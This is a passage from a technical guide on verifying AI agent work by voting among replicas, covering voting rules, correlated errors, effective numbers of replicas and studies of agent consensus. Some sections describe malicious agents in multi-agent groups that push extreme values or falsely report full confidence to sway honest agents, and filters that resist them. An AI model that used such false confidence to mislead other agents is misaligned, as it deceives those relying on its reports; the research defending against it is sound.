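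If the agents answer in prose, a language model can group the answers that mean the same thing. But it may group "the supplier owes €300" with "the supplier owes €300 if it confirms the March return", although the condition could decide whether the company should write at all. One safeguard is to group two answers only if each follows from the other. Here the second follows from the first, but not the reverse. A better safeguard is to make the agents put the amount, the reason and any conditions in separate fields, so that the model has to judge only the parts that a simple program can't compare.

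If the replicas write programs, the voter can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Comparing the text is useless, because two correct programs seldom look alike. Finding a rare difference takes many inputs. If only one of the two programs had the circumcircle mistake, 10,000 random inputs would expose it about 98% of the time. For the discount terms, picking the awkward cases by hand would be quicker, such as a payment on day 30 and one on day 31.

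When agents have changed a database, the voter can compare the final states. It should ignore details that differ between sound runs, such as row numbers and entry times, but check all the fields that matter. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn against checking only that a record exists, since an incomplete record would pass. The final state can also omit some of what an agent did. A run that paid a supplier twice and then reversed one payment leaves the same balance as a run that paid once, and a letter to the supplier may not appear in the ledger. The verifier should therefore also compare the logs of outgoing payments and messages.

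### Voting rules

A majority rule accepts an answer that gets more than half the votes. A plurality rule accepts the answer with the most votes, even if that is less than half. Under a unanimity rule, the voter abstains unless all the replicas agree. The verifier can also keep adding runs until one answer leads the next by a fixed number of votes, k.

The table compares some of these rules for a yes-or-no verdict that each run gets right 90% of the time, assuming the runs fail independently.

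| Rule | Average number of runs | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Unanimity of three, otherwise abstain | 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% |
| First answer to lead by two | 2.4 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| First answer to lead by three | 3.7 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

Requiring unanimity results in few mistakes, but it would send 270 out of 1,000 invoices to the accountant. This may be worthwhile before an action that nobody can undo, but it is a lot of work for a first look at the ledger.

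Waiting for a lead of three gives the same share of wrong verdicts as requiring unanimity among three (one in 730), but it settles disputed cases with more runs instead of abstaining. It is wrong less often than a majority of five and needs fewer runs on average, because easy cases stop after three votes. A hard case can take many runs, so the verifier needs a limit after which a person decides. The verifier should fix both k and the limit in advance, because adding runs until the answer looks right favours whatever the verifier expected.

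Majority and plurality differ when more than two answers are possible. Suppose two of five runs find an overpayment of €300 and the others find €240, €275 and €310. Plurality selects €300, while the majority rule selects nothing. Plurality gives an answer more often, but with weaker support, and it can select the wrong answer when runs write the same amount differently. If three runs correctly report "€300", "300 EUR" and "300.00", and two both wrongly report "€240", a plurality voter that compares the exact text will select €240.

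None of these rules protects against a mistake that most runs share. In that case, a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Voting after every step or once at the end

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a run gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. A single run then succeeds 37% of the time. If three runs each do the whole task and then vote, at least two of them are right only 30% of the time, so the vote does worse than one run. If they vote after every step and continue from the winning answer, they succeed 97% of the time. Both methods take 300 steps of work, but voting after every step is more reliable because it needs only two runs to get each step right, and they can be a different two each time. A vote at the end needs the same two runs to get all 100 steps right.

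Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but mistakes also lead to others. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in long runs, one wrong step makes the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Software-engineering agents often recovered because their environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents that operated a computer through its screen noticed their errors but stayed stuck without such feedback. This suggests that voting early matters most where nothing else in the environment would reveal the mistake.

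In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took voting after every step to an extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

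In MAKER, each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model without extended reasoning, handled a single move. The prompt contained the previous move, the current position of all the disks and a simple procedure. The model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise make the only legal move with another disk. It returned the move and the resulting position, and the system accepted the first answer to lead by three votes. Before counting votes, the system discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, because earlier tests had linked both problems to confused reasoning.

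Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance of success from p, the probability that one response is right. In the worst case, all the wrong responses agree with one another, and the right answer wins a step with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For a task with s steps, the chance of getting every step right is this number to the power s. If the model makes one error in a thousand moves, a single attempt at the whole puzzle is practically certain to fail. Requiring a two-vote lead at each move gives about a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

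The system solved the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed three votes, but one needed 18. The model received each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top. In the wrong responses for that move, it read one list from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be the top disk instead of disk 2. Two of the competing answers made the same illegal move with disk 13 but recorded the disk at opposite ends of the list. The voter required both the move and the resulting position to match exactly, so it counted them as different answers. This split the wrong vote, which can only have helped the right answer.

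The errors were also partly correlated. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs never failed on the same move. But in the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected if the errors were independent. Discarding the long and malformed responses removed some of these cases.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Each move has one right answer, so the voter can compare answers exactly. The position of the disks contains everything the next call needs, and the moves are about equally difficult. The whole plan is known in advance, and Meyerson and colleagues put it in the prompt to test whether the model could follow a plan rather than find one. They acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle. Nothing happens outside the computer, so repeated attempts have no side effects.

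The result depends on small steps. With one error in a thousand moves, a call that handled 10,000 moves at once would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts. The correct answer would hardly ever appear among the votes, let alone lead by three.

On a task with a few hard steps, the same vote did much worse. *LEAD* (2026) applied it to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces on a line have to change places, and found that errors were concentrated in particular moves. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one of these moves and the right answer otherwise, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the wrong answer 77% of the time. *LEAD* got further on the puzzle by combining information across several steps.

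Many tasks also lack a known plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand a goal but break it down into incomplete or badly ordered steps. Voting on each step then only ensures that the agents carry out the bad plan accurately. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that agents also vote on the plan, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. However, plans are harder to compare than moves in a puzzle.

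Voting after every step also has a drawback that the arithmetic leaves out. All the replicas continue from the winning answer, so if it is wrong, none of them is still working from a different one. For the invoices, a mixture seems best. The company can first have the agents vote on the meaning of the discount clause, or have a person decide it, because hundreds of later results depend on it. The individual invoices don't depend on one another, so each run can then work through them separately, and the company can compare the complete lists at the end.

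### When every good answer is different

Three agents that draft a letter to a supplier will write three different letters, all of which may be fine, so a voter that checks for identical answers will find no match.

One response is to merge the drafts. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes instructions for a model that combines several long answers into one. The model should keep an important point even if only one answer covers it, and resolve contradictions instead of averaging them. It must not mention that there were several answers. Omitting this makes the result easier to read, but a verifier can no longer see which claims came from a single run. A separate list of the claims, showing which runs support or contradict each one, would help.

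In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed another approach, called reliability amplification. It starts with an agent that usually behaves well but fails with a small probability ε, possibly by trying to cause harm. The verifier runs three copies of the agent, lets them discuss the task and asks each to propose an action. Each copy then approves any number of the three proposals. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.

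With ε at 1%, two or more of the three copies fail together about 0.03% of the time, if they fail independently. Exactly one copy fails about 3% of the time, so most of the risk comes from that case. If the two sound copies can't recognise the bad proposal, the group does no better than picking at random. It chooses the bad proposal in a third of these cases, and the total failure rate is still about 1%. If the group chooses the bad proposal in only a tenth of these cases, the total falls to about 0.3%. The gain therefore depends on the agents' ability to recognise a good answer that they didn't write.

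Voting can help only if the copies can tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano's example is an agent that chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't tell which is bad, any answer they pick still has a 1% chance of being the bad one.

In tasks with several steps, the agents need to agree on more than the next action. Suppose one agent writes to the supplier because it plans to claim the refund first and renegotiate the contract later. The group adopts its letter, and the agent then fails. The other two can't use the letter unless they know the plan behind it. Christiano therefore requires the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. In practice, this could be a short note that they agree on together with the action.

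The method also needs agents of similar ability, because a much more capable one could mislead the others even when they outnumber it. A group of three can then be worse than a single agent, since it is almost three times as likely to include a bad one. Discussion takes time away from the task, too. And the argument assumes that failure is rare on every input. If most copies misread a clause, they would approve one another's mistakes.

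This proposal is theoretical, but a verifier can still use its main idea by having each agent submit a draft, then showing all the drafts to all the agents and letting each agent approve any number of drafts.

### Agreement without a trusted voter

The methods described so far rely on a trusted program to count the votes. Sometimes no such program is available, for example when agents from several companies must agree on one figure and no company trusts another's software. Classical methods can guarantee agreement if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. Language models that simply talk to one another have no such guarantee, and experiments suggest that they often fail to agree.

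In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, agents proposed whole numbers from 0 to 50 and had up to 50 rounds to agree on a number that an honest agent had started with. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four did better than groups of 16. Telling the agents that some members might be malicious, when none were, reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

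When the group did contain malicious agents, they mostly prevented a decision and seldom caused a wrong one. This is the better failure for a verifier, because it's easy to notice when a group runs out of time. But the malicious agents couldn't send different messages to different members, so the experiment didn't test the attack that makes the classical problem hard.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, show that a little ordinary code can help agents agree when some of them are malicious. They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using a small Llama model. With four malicious agents, which is within the classical limit, the group agreed in at most half of the trials. They then added a filter based on a method from the 1980s. To guard against up to four malicious agents, the filter removes the four highest and four lowest proposals before each honest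 agent sees them. With the filter, the groups agreed in 90 to 100% of trials.

This was an easy test for the filter, however, because the malicious agents pushed for very high or very low numbers, which are the ones it removes. Anand and Pappas note that proposals within the honest range could get past it. Each of these settings had only ten trials, and agreement on any number counted as success. For real figures, the companies would also have to make sure that the number is correct.

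Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much more optimistic result in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, the conference version of the study in which networks of seven agents withstood six malicious members. The malicious members were simply weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside the honest GPT-4o mini. Before any discussion, 63 to 71% of the seven agents' answers to the mathematics questions were right. The one honest agent can account for only 14 percentage points of that, so the malicious agents were right more than half the time. Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones don't.

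They then designed a voting method based on confidence. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the network then selects the answer with the highest average confidence, even if only one agent supports it. The network got every question right when a separate classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal activity. When the agents instead stated their own confidence, the method worked on mathematics but gave the right result on only 20 to 40% of the questions about safe behaviour.

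A dishonest agent can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this with four honest agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries that gave a weaker model's answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for students, the honest agents at first got every answer right. After the agents exchanged answers under the confidence method, only 10% of the honest agents' answers were right.

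The same study proposes that each agent score the answers it receives and ignore the sender's stated confidence. The agent then discards up to three answers that it scores below its own and reconsiders the question with the rest. With this method, the honest agents were right 93% of the time, which is far better than 10% but worse than before they talked. The method also relies on the agents' judgement, so an overconfident agent can reject a correct answer and keep its own mistake. Four of the seven agents were honest, so a trusted program that picked the most common first answer would have been right on every problem.

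## Calculating how much agreement is worth

If three replicas all report that the company overpaid invoice 412, the verifier has more reason to believe it than if only one did. How much more depends on how often each replica is wrong and on how much of that error the replicas share. The calculation is simplest if they share none of it.

### Three independent replicas

Suppose again that each replica gives the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 10% of the invoices, and that the replicas fail independently. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance that the first two are wrong and the third is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. Any of the three could be the one that's right, so the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.9%, or 2.7%. The majority is therefore wrong 0.1% + 2.7% = 2.8% of the time, which is the figure in the earlier table of voting rules.

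All three runs are right on 72.9% of the invoices (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so they are unanimous on 73%. A unanimous verdict is therefore wrong 0.14% of the time (0.1 / 73). On the remaining 27%, the runs split two to one, with the majority right on 24.3% of all invoices and wrong on 2.7%. A two-to-one verdict is therefore wrong one time in ten, as often as a single run, because two opposite votes cancel out and leave one.

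These rates are averages over all the invoices. If the company overpaid only 4% of them, then when three independent runs all report an overpayment, they are wrong about 3% of the time, because there are many more chances for a false alarm among the other 96%.

### A cause that all the replicas share

Now suppose 30% of each replica's failures come from a cause that makes every replica fail at once, such as an ambiguous discount clause. Each replica still fails on 10% of the invoices, so the shared cause affects 3% of them. Each replica also fails on another 7% of all invoices, which are among the 97% that the cause doesn't affect. On that 97%, each replica fails independently with probability 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7.2%.

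Where the common cause applies, the majority is always wrong. Elsewhere it is wrong with probability 3 × 0.072² × 0.928 + 0.072³, or about 1.49%. The total is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0149 = 4.4%.

All three replicas are wrong on 3.04% of the invoices (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³) and all three are right on 77.5% (0.97 × 0.928³). A unanimous verdict is therefore wrong 3.8% of the time (3.04 / 80.5). These replicas agree more often than the independent ones did, but when they agree they are wrong more than 25 times as often.

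| Replicas | Majority wrong, if independent | Majority wrong, with the common cause | Unanimous verdict wrong, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 31 | practically 0% | 3.0% | 24% |

Adding replicas can't bring the majority's error rate below 3%, because more votes don't help when all the replicas are wrong. It removes only errors that the replicas don't share.

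Among 31 replicas, at least one usually makes a mistake of its own, so unanimous right verdicts become rare. The common cause still produces a unanimous wrong verdict on 3% of the invoices, which is why the last column rises. The 3% figure assumes that the cause affects every replica, which a real ambiguity may not do.

Engineers use the same model for hardware and call the shared proportion of failures β. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites data that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. In one example, a system needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but on only about 0.5% with a realistic allowance for common causes.

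Littlewood doubts that β stays the same as components improve, because removing individual faults may leave the common ones in place. Suppose the company switches to a better model that is wrong on 5% of the invoices instead of 10%. If β stays at 30%, the majority of three is wrong 1.9% of the time. If the new model still misreads the same 3% of the invoices, the majority is wrong 3.1% of the time. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way for hardware or software. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models agree more often on their wrong answers, which points to the less favourable case.

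### Correlated votes and the effective number of replicas

A verifier seldom knows which failures had a common cause, but it can measure how strongly two replicas' errors are related, usually by their correlation, ρ.

Write 1 for a wrong vote and 0 for a right one, and let p be the probability that a vote is wrong. The variance of a single vote, which measures its spread around the average, is p(1 − p). If n replicas vote, the variance of their total contains this term n times. It also contains a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each replica paired with each of the others, which makes n(n − 1) terms. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average vote, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out:

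p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For m independent replicas, the variance would be p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of replicas:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five replicas with ρ = 0.5 are worth 5 / 3, or 1.67 independent ones. Ten are worth 1.82, and adding more can't raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2. Survey statisticians use the same formula because ten people from one household tell them less about a country than ten strangers do.

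Published correlations give small effective numbers. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 between frontier models, which makes three such models worth 1.4 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt had an average correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6. Combinations from the same model family correlated at 0.53 and those from different families at 0.34, so adding a new prompt for a model already in the panel helped little. The panel still did better than any of its members.

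The effective number describes how much the average vote varies. It doesn't give the probability that the replicas fail together, because the formula uses only the correlation between pairs, and different patterns of failure can have the same correlation.

For comparison with the common cause, suppose 28.5% of the questions are tricky. On each tricky question, each replica independently has a 35% chance of being wrong. The replicas are never wrong on the other questions.

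| | Common cause | Tricky questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each replica wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Correlation between two replicas' errors | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Effective number of three replicas | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| All three wrong | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Majority of three wrong | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Majority of a very large number wrong | 3% | practically 0% |

With three replicas, voting works better against the common cause than on the tricky questions, but with hundreds it works better on the tricky questions, because most replicas get each of them right. The effective number is the same in both cases, so the verifier can't use it to predict which to expect.

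Using the effective number as an exponent is also a mistake. If five replicas are each wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 1.67, and raising 0.1 to that power gives a 2.1% chance that all five are wrong together. The true chance is 5.3% if the correlation comes from a common cause.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives a ratio of variances for the raw errors only if those errors all have the same variance. For yes-or-no votes, this means that the replicas should have similar error rates. A panel with a high effective number can still be inaccurate, since a weak model can raise the number by making different mistakes from the others.

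### Why independent runs fail together on hard tasks

The replicas had no common cause of failure on the tricky questions, and their errors on any one question were independent. Their errors were correlated over the whole set only because some questions were harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this happens whenever difficulty varies. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a job, and defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. For an AI agent, the difficulty of an invoice is the share of runs that would get it wrong.

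They explain the effect with two similar coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails 26% of the time (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. When one coin lands tails, the second condition is more likely, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. In the same way, one run's mistake on an invoice is a sign that the invoice is hard, which makes other runs more likely to get it wrong.

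In general, the probability that two runs both fail on a randomly chosen task is

(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty.

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every task is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in practice. A low failure rate therefore doesn't imply independence. In one of their examples, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and only 10% of programs fail on even the hardest inputs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough for the majority to fail less than once in a billion inputs, but the model with varying difficulty requires 17. Eckhardt and Lee assumed the distribution of difficulty in this example because they had no data from which to estimate one.

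On tasks that more than half of all runs fail, adding enough replicas makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. Suppose that a run has a 5% chance of getting a simple invoice wrong and a 55% chance of getting a hard one wrong, and that one invoice in ten is hard. A single run is wrong 10% of the time. The error rate falls to 6.4% with a majority of three and 6.0% with a majority of five, but it is 8.4% with a majority of 101. With still more votes, it rises back towards 10%, and almost all the errors are on hard invoices.

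Changing the method can help because it changes which tasks are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each task, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

(average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

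A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that half the invoices have discounts and the other half have part payments. Method A fails on 20% of the discounts and never on the part payments, while method B does the reverse. Each method fails on 10% of all the invoices, but they never fail on the same one. Two runs of method A would both fail on 2% of the invoices, twice the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

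Real methods seldom complement each other so well. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that the correlation was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. It was negative in another experiment, but they call that case rather contrived. They also warn that mixing methods can make a two-out-of-three vote worse, even if all the methods are equally reliable on average. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) applies these models to programs written by language models and finds that correlated failures remain.

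### Where the error levels off

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how far the error can fall as correlated models join a vote. In their account, each model has a hidden score on each question and gives a wrong answer if the score falls below a threshold. The score has one part that all the models share, representing the difficulty of the question, and another part peculiar to the model. Adding models averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared part. If every model is wrong with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation r, the error approaches

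Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √r),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal (bell) curve and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This limit holds even for the best possible way of combining the answers.

Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average r of 0.55 for 12 models on true-or-false questions from medical exams. If each model were wrong 10% of the time, the formula would give a limit of 4.2%. The correlation between errors would be about 0.28, lower than r because r describes the hidden scores. Both columns of the previous table had this same error correlation, with limits of 3% and practically zero.

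In tests by Turkmen and colleagues, the lowest average error was 16.3%, with five models. The best single model was wrong 17% of the time, so the other four added very little. With more models, the error stopped falling and then rose. Correlation explains only part of this, because the researchers used examples to estimate the rule for combining the answers. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns of yes and no, and many of these were rare or missing in the examples.

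The accuracy of a simpler vote also levels off as copies are added. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small open models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. Going from two copies to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Five copies were worth 1.06 to 1.40 independent ones, and 30 copies were worth 1.07 to 1.53.

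For independent samples of one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič note that the correlation is the variance of the difficulty divided by p(1 − p). It measures how unevenly the model's mistakes are spread over the questions, so samples can be correlated without influencing one another. They also derive that voting on yes-or-no questions can gain at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). A model that is wrong 10% of the time, with ρ = 0.8, can gain at most 3.6 percentage points from any number of votes.

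These effective numbers are probably too low for agents that reason at length. Most of the models had to answer before explaining, which made their answers more repetitive. The two that reasoned first had lower correlations and gained 2.8 and 7.2 points when going from one copy to 30.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates of unknown quantities, about 87% of the squared error came from a bias that all copies of a model shared on a given question. Averaging the copies' estimates reduced the error by only about 6%. The combined estimate of five models from different developers had about 26% less error than their individual estimates had on average, because some of their biases cancelled out.

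### Measuring dependence on tasks with known answers

None of these formulas gives the level of dependence between two particular replicas. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that it has to be measured rather than assumed. For the invoices, measuring it requires a set of old ones whose correct treatment the company knows.

1. **Choose tasks that resemble the real work.** Include hard cases in their usual proportion. If hard cases are rare, test extra ones separately and give them their real weight in the averages.
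2. **Give every task to each replica.** Record 1 for a wrong result and 0 for a right one.
3. **Count the tasks on which both replicas are wrong.** Note separately how often they give the *same* wrong answer, because a voter would notice the other cases.
4. **Compare the joint failure rate with the product of the two single rates.** The product is what independence predicts.
5. **Compute the correlation.** Subtract the product from the joint rate, and divide by √[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)], where a and b are the single failure rates.
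6. **With three or more replicas, average the correlation over all pairs** to find the effective number. Also count how often the majority fails and how often all of them fail, since pairs alone don't determine this.

Suppose replica A is wrong on 30 of 300 invoices, replica B on 24, and both on 10. Their error rates are 10% and 8%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.8% of invoices, or 2.4 of the 300. Both are actually wrong on 3.3%. The correlation between their errors is (0.033 − 0.008) / 0.081, or about 0.31, which makes the two replicas worth 1.5 independent ones.

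Ten joint failures are too few for a precise estimate, because they fit a true rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 6%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the bootstrap, which resamples the original data, to estimate the uncertainty of an effective number. The study recorded the errors of nine models on 1,000 labelled items, drew 1,000 of those items with replacement 10,000 times, and recalculated the effective number each time. The middle 95% of the results form an interval that applies only to those models and that kind of task, so a verifier who changes either has to measure again.

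Two replicas can still have joint failures even if a test finds none. If they fail together on 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing no joint failure in 300 tasks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none in 300 tasks therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At that confidence level, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without a joint failure, or about 4,600 for 99% confidence. Littlewood and colleagues give the 4,600 figure for a single system.

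If each replica is wrong on 5% of invoices and their errors are independent, two replicas will both be wrong on 0.25% of invoices, or less than one in 300. A sample of 300 invoices would then contain no joint failures about 47% of the time. If the replicas fail together twice as often as that, the sample would still contain none about 22% of the time, so a clean sample doesn't show that they are independent. A majority of three independent replicas would be wrong 0.7% of the time. If a common cause makes each pair fail together on 1% of invoices, which is about the upper limit after a clean sample, the majority would be wrong 1.3% of the time. A company with only 300 old invoices to test on should plan for the 1.3% error rate.

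## Reading agreement when replicas may share a mistake or a motive

Measuring dependence between replicas requires old tasks with known answers, which many verifiers don't have. Without them, a verifier sees only how often the runs agree and has to rely on other people's experience to judge how good a sign that is. Three studies from 2026 tested agreement on large sets of questions, and all found that it is weaker evidence than it looks, though some of their figures look worse at first than they are.

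### Five models and five ways to vote

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked whether polling language models makes their answers more truthful when no program can check the answers. They gave five open models, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, 335 questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures (temperature sets how random a model's word choices are).

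Besides a plain majority vote, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, weighting votes by how popular the model expected an answer to be, and picking the answer that got more votes than the models had predicted. The last rule can find the right answer even when only a minority knows it. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that most others will say Philadelphia, so Harrisburg gets more votes than people predict. None of the five rules helped consistently, even with 125 votes from all the models together. On questions about future events, every rule did about as well as tossing a coin.

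Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes answers more random, changed the leading answer in only 2.9% of 1,575 combinations of question and model. The 25 answers could still vary a lot without changing the leading answer, for example if a model answered yes 80% of the time at both temperatures.

In another test, some pairs of models agreed more often than chance on questions with no right answer. The models received 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and had to choose A, B, C or D after each one. Agreement reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale already allows for how often each model picks each letter, so something in the strings, perhaps a capital B near the end, probably led both models in a pair to the same choice.

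The design made voting look less effective than it can be. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. The questions also had only one wrong answer each, so every mistaken vote went to it, whereas voting helps most when wrong answers differ from one another. This counts against the view of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that yes-or-no questions are the most favourable case for polling.

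Their results on common sense are also hard to explain. GPT-oss-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of questions. This could happen only if its votes were fairly close on most questions, and close votes should often produce a different winner when the temperature changes. But the models' leading answers changed in just 1.5% of cases on the common-sense questions, so the low majority-vote score may be a scoring error.

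### When one model agrees with itself

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each participant drew 50 answers to each assigned question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers up to 999. Stronger agreement went with more right answers in every test, but only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59.

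Ding reports results on GPQA for GPT-4.1, the study's "frontier" model. Each entry is one participant's 50 answers to one question. In 77% of entries, at least 80% of the answers agreed. In 48% of those high-agreement entries (95% interval 40 to 56%), the answer they agreed on was wrong.

Readers can learn little about agreement from an error rate of 48% unless they compare it with the model's overall error rate. The last column of the table is derived from the other three.

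| Model on GPQA | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong in those entries | Wrong in all entries | Wrong in the other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% | about 65% |

For GPT-4.1, the error rate at high agreement was only four percentage points below its overall rate. Its runs agreed on most questions, including many that it got wrong, so high agreement did little to separate the good answers from the bad. High agreement was a much better sign of a correct answer from mini. When agreement was low, all the models were usually wrong, with error rates of 62 to 70%.

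GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was answering without step-by-step reasoning, so the 48% doesn't apply to current agents. Ding ran a small check on newer models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 42% overall. At the same level of agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time, compared with 37% overall. A few GPQA questions seem to have a faulty answer key, so some answers counted as wrong may be right.

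Part of the agreement depended on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same leading answer in only 56% of cases, and mini in 35%. Rewording the question did not always help. Participants wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked.

The samples could agree like this without influencing one another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they used the other participants' results to estimate how often the model chose each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes at those rates. The simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers for GPQA and 59 to 78% for AIME. Differences between the participants' prompts may explain the rest,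 because the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement when Zhang and colleagues ran five open models with one fixed prompt.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Mixing models makes agreement more informative, but different models can still share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from different developers. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The study concludes that voting doesn't help because the models tend to fail on the same questions.

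That is too harsh, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored 74.6%. A verifier who doesn't know which model is best would gain about ten points by voting, while one who does know would lose six. The study reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group as a whole knew the answers. But 15 models choosing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

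Unanimity was a much better sign of a correct answer than a majority. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they chose the same wrong option on all five, a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time, compared with about 78% for the majority vote on the remaining questions. Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on an official resolution that the models hadn't received. Two others had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models chose something more specific. A sixteenth model would probably not have helped with any of these three.

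### When wrong answers scatter

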